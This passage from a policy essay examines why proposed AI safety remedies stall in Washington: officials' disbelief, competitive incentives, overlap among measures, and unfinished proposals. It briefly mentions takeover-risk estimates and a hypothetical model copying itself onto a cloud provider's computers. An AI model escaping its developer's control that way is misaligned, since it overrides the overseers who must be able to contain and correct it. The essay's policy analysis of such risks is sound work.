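The larger difficulty is that people who accept the danger don't control every decision. Trump wants companies to police themselves, and Huang says no new laws are necessary. Both resist binding rules, whether the proposal is Amodei's licensing, Sanders's ban or the AI Futures Project's treaty. If those three agreed on one bill, they would have a stronger case in Congress, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

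## The case that something else is the obstacle

A remedy that everyone who fears AI agreed on would still fail if the officials who had to adopt it didn't believe in the danger. Some critics therefore think disbelief is a much bigger obstacle than disagreement over remedies. Others blame the profits from continuing to develop AI. Still others say that the remedies hardly conflict, or that few people have worked them out in enough detail for anyone to adopt.

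### Whether the people in charge accept the danger

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) argues that AI safety no longer lacks good ideas. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, and thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried.

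Companies neglect precautions they already know about. SaferAI, a group that rates how companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59%. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to think that preventing misalignment would take a brilliant new insight. Shlegeris now says "we just really know a list of 40 things" that would probably remove most of the problem. He says none of them seem very hard, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many the companies have the time or appetite to do.

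The remark supports Segerie's claim that the obstacle is not a lack of ideas. But a lack of time and appetite seems to come more from competition than from ignorance. Segerie also accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a person could want all 40 measures and still want a ban.

Segerie cites estimates by another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with today's level of effort and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown, though he later raised the second figure to about 19%. The estimates show this only if determined governments would choose that agreement. Governments that were just as determined but expected a slowdown to backfire would do something else.

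The estimate about policymakers is a guess based largely on Segerie's own meetings. He says at least half of his meetings with senior policymakers began with someone who did not know that serious people were worried. Officials who agree to meet CeSIA are not a random sample, and Segerie, as he says, has a stake in concluding that the world needs more such meetings.

He supports the estimate with two counts. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". Counting words misses people who describe the danger differently, and by a broader count about 7% of the submissions raised something like loss of control. Some organisations also avoid mentioning the danger on purpose. About ten groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, submitted a joint text to another consultation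 that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would otherwise stop reading.

The other count covers the US Congress, where 40 members, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. Segerie says that the number has risen from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. The starting number and the doubling rate can't both be right for the whole period, since a handful doubling that often would have reached several hundred by mid-2026. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson at an earlier hearing, saying that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

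In September 2026 the warnings became hard to miss. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Dozens of lawmakers from both parties were already promoting new rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for every senator and that a Republican congresswoman called for a special session on AI.

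But many who heard the warnings rejected them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the industry was overstating the risk of AI wiping out humanity, and Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported on 23 September that Republicans were still dismissing the warnings as a money grab.

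Segerie's claim that policymakers have never heard the argument is therefore less true of Washington than it was, though it may still hold elsewhere. His broader point, that many people in power don't accept the danger, describes Washington very well. People who have heard the argument and don't believe it are harder to persuade than people who haven't heard it. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people.

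The Speaker also said that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, and he may doubt the danger partly because he associates it with that remedy. If so, he is reacting like the participants in Campbell and Kay's experiments, and advocates might persuade him more easily by proposing a different remedy.

Lawmakers who accepted the danger still disagreed about what to do. Some Democrats wanted Sanders's ban, while others wanted tougher safety reviews or compulsory reports. Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan or, in some cases, even agreed that Congress needed to act. Disbelief in the danger and disagreement about the response were each blocking legislation.

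### What companies and governments gain by continuing

A company can agree that AI is dangerous, support the proposed remedy and still keep developing it, because it would lose by stopping alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic saying that AI developers carry on even though they "believe their technology could cause human extinction". The leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, but competition, profit and Trump's opposition stand in the way.

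A government could test whether companies oppose a rule because they fear falling behind or because they disagree about the remedy. It could offer a rule that bound every competitor, with inspections good enough to catch cheats. A company that only feared falling behind should accept, while one that thought the rule would make AI more dangerous, or give power to the wrong people, should still refuse.

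A company might also refuse because the rule would cut everyone's profits. To test this, the government could offer to cover part of the loss. If the company then dropped its objections, they were probably about money.

### How far the remedies are compatible

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because people with very different final aims could support the same first steps. Huamani quotes OpenAI as wanting a federal law to include independent assessments, better cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Supporters of other remedies want much of this too.

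| Measure | Some of its supporters | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Anthropic, OpenAI and senators from both parties | Other developers could learn from a failure before repeating it |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Nvidia accepting auditors voluntarily | Someone other than the developer would check its safeguards |
| Better security | Anthropic and OpenAI, while the open-weights letter also warns that intruders can steal closed models | Theft and escape would become harder |
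| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic, and Scher and colleagues | Staff could report what evaluators miss |
| Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research | OpenAI and the AI Futures Project | Governments would have more warning of a sudden acceleration |

These measures would not be enough for people who want a halt. On the day Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. With all five measures in force, outsiders would have examined Astra and OpenAI would have had to report any incidents, but the company could still have released the model.

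Supporters of licensing would get most of the information they want, but no authority that could act on it. Supporters of compute limits would get auditors who could later enforce a cap, but nothing would slow down in the meantime. The measures would also spread the careful habits that Anthropic's Race to the Top is supposed to encourage. But Amodei has said that careful development is no longer enough, so the measures would fall short by his standard as well.

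The open-weights camp would probably be the most satisfied, because none of the measures forbids developers from publishing their models. Incident reports would be less complete for open models, since developers can't see what other people do with the copies they download.

The camps therefore conflict only over measures that stop or slow somebody. Amodei expects something similar between countries. He thinks the easiest agreement with China would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

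Even a widely supported measure can stall when lawmakers attach a disputed one to it. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would require large developers to publish safety plans, which most camps want. But it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so some safety advocates and Democrats do not support it. This helps explain why Congress has not passed even the modest measures.

### Proposals that nobody has finished writing

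A remedy can also fail because it is little more than a slogan. *Our current big stupid* imagines that 40% of people come to fear losing control of AI as much as safety researchers do, and asks whether anyone has a plan for that moment. The author complains that researchers write endlessly about how AI works but almost never about how governments could stop dangerous AI if the public wanted them to. The author suggests, for example, studying the AI chip supply chain as closely as governments study uranium enrichment.

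The complaint no longer applies to the most ambitious remedies. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty with numerical limits, and the AI Futures Project has described how inspectors might check a cap on research compute. Many smaller ideas have had less attention.

In 2025, a Washington advocate listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody was writing up as law or taking to politicians. Nobody had settled who would staff a proposed hotline between the United States and China, or what the Americans should do if China didn't answer. Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI developers had not decided how much cover to require. The advocate argued that legislators are too busy to fill in such details and will turn to an easier bill.

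The list also included an antitrust waiver for companies that want to discuss safety. Researchers had suggested one in 2021, but nobody had drafted the letter that an official would need to sign. Five years later, Amodei was still asking for a waiver. The government could have acted much faster with a finished draft, though an official might still not have signed it.

Other orphaned proposals advanced once powerful people wanted them. By late 2026, the White House was setting up an incident hotline with China, and location tracking for chips was close to becoming law. Political demand may therefore matter more than having a perfect draft ready.

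Some policies on the list lack promoters because people disagree about them. One reader thought only the waiver, the hotline and chip monitoring were both clearly good and important. They couldn't tell whether easier visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance or a boycott of autonomous weapons would do more good than harm. Drafting a policy can expose such doubts, because the author has to say who would do what, and people who liked the slogan may dislike the details.

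The advocate wanted more people to write and promote specific bills. Segerie agrees that the field needs more advocates, and cites an estimate of 3.6 researchers for each advocate in American AI governance. But someone at CeSIA, replying to the catalogue, argued that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, so explaining the risks might be more urgent than promoting any one policy. They also complained that everyone in AI safety was pushing their own idea. The advocate had tried to coordinate American groups and found that sharing information did not unite them behind one task, because they had different funders, principles and interests.

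If more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, a successful awareness campaign will produce more people who disagree about solutions. Roughly this happened in Congress in September 2026, when alarm grew quickly and proposals multiplied, but no bill gained enough support to pass. In a forum comment, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie himself quotes another writer's observation that people's next question is almost always what the speaker proposes to do, rather than whether the problem is real. Advocates who raise the alarm therefore need a proposal ready.

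Companies' safety policies are also unfinished. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself from a company's computers to a cloud provider's but fail to improve itself further. The company, the cloud provider and the government might then discuss what to do for the first time in the middle of the crisis.

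Part of the reason is financial, because everyone benefits when one company prepares for an emergency, but that company pays the cost. A company also loses some freedom if it says in advance exactly when it will act. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a simulated climate disaster if together they contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

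Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each company or agency would state what would make it act, what it would do and how much money or staff it had set aside. The plans would then be checked for gaps and conflicts between them. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still file such plans, because they only have to say what they would do if it happened. This makes the registry easier to agree on than a pause or a cap. The registry would not settle whether to build superintelligence, and a plan for a model that has already escaped everyone's control may be worthless.

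### When it helps to try several remedies

Disagreement can be useful when nobody knows which remedy will work, because it stops everyone from committing to the wrong one. Suppose each of two remedies has a 40% chance of preventing catastrophe if everyone works on it, and a 30% chance if only half of them do. If two camps work on separate remedies, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, provided the remedies don't interfere with each other and succeed or fail independently.

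If both remedies work only when alignment turns out to be easy, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works is 30%. If each remedy interferes with the other and lowers its chance to 20%, the combined chance is 36%, which is worse than if everyone had chosen either one.

State laws are a good example of where variety helps. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting critical incidents. Neither rule stops the other from working, and officials can compare the reports to learn which deadline works better. A three-year override of state laws could end that comparison before officials learn much from it.

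A treaty is different because it needs nearly every important country to join. If the United States and China each back a different treaty, they get less than half the benefit of either, and may get nothing. A company that stays at the frontier in case the talks fail can also leave the negotiators with less time.

Nobody can recall a dangerous model once a developer has openly released it, so a release can permanently undo other remedies. Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will publish. Governments that want licensing for the most dangerous models therefore have to agree on it before anyone publishes one, whereas states can experiment with different reporting deadlines for years.
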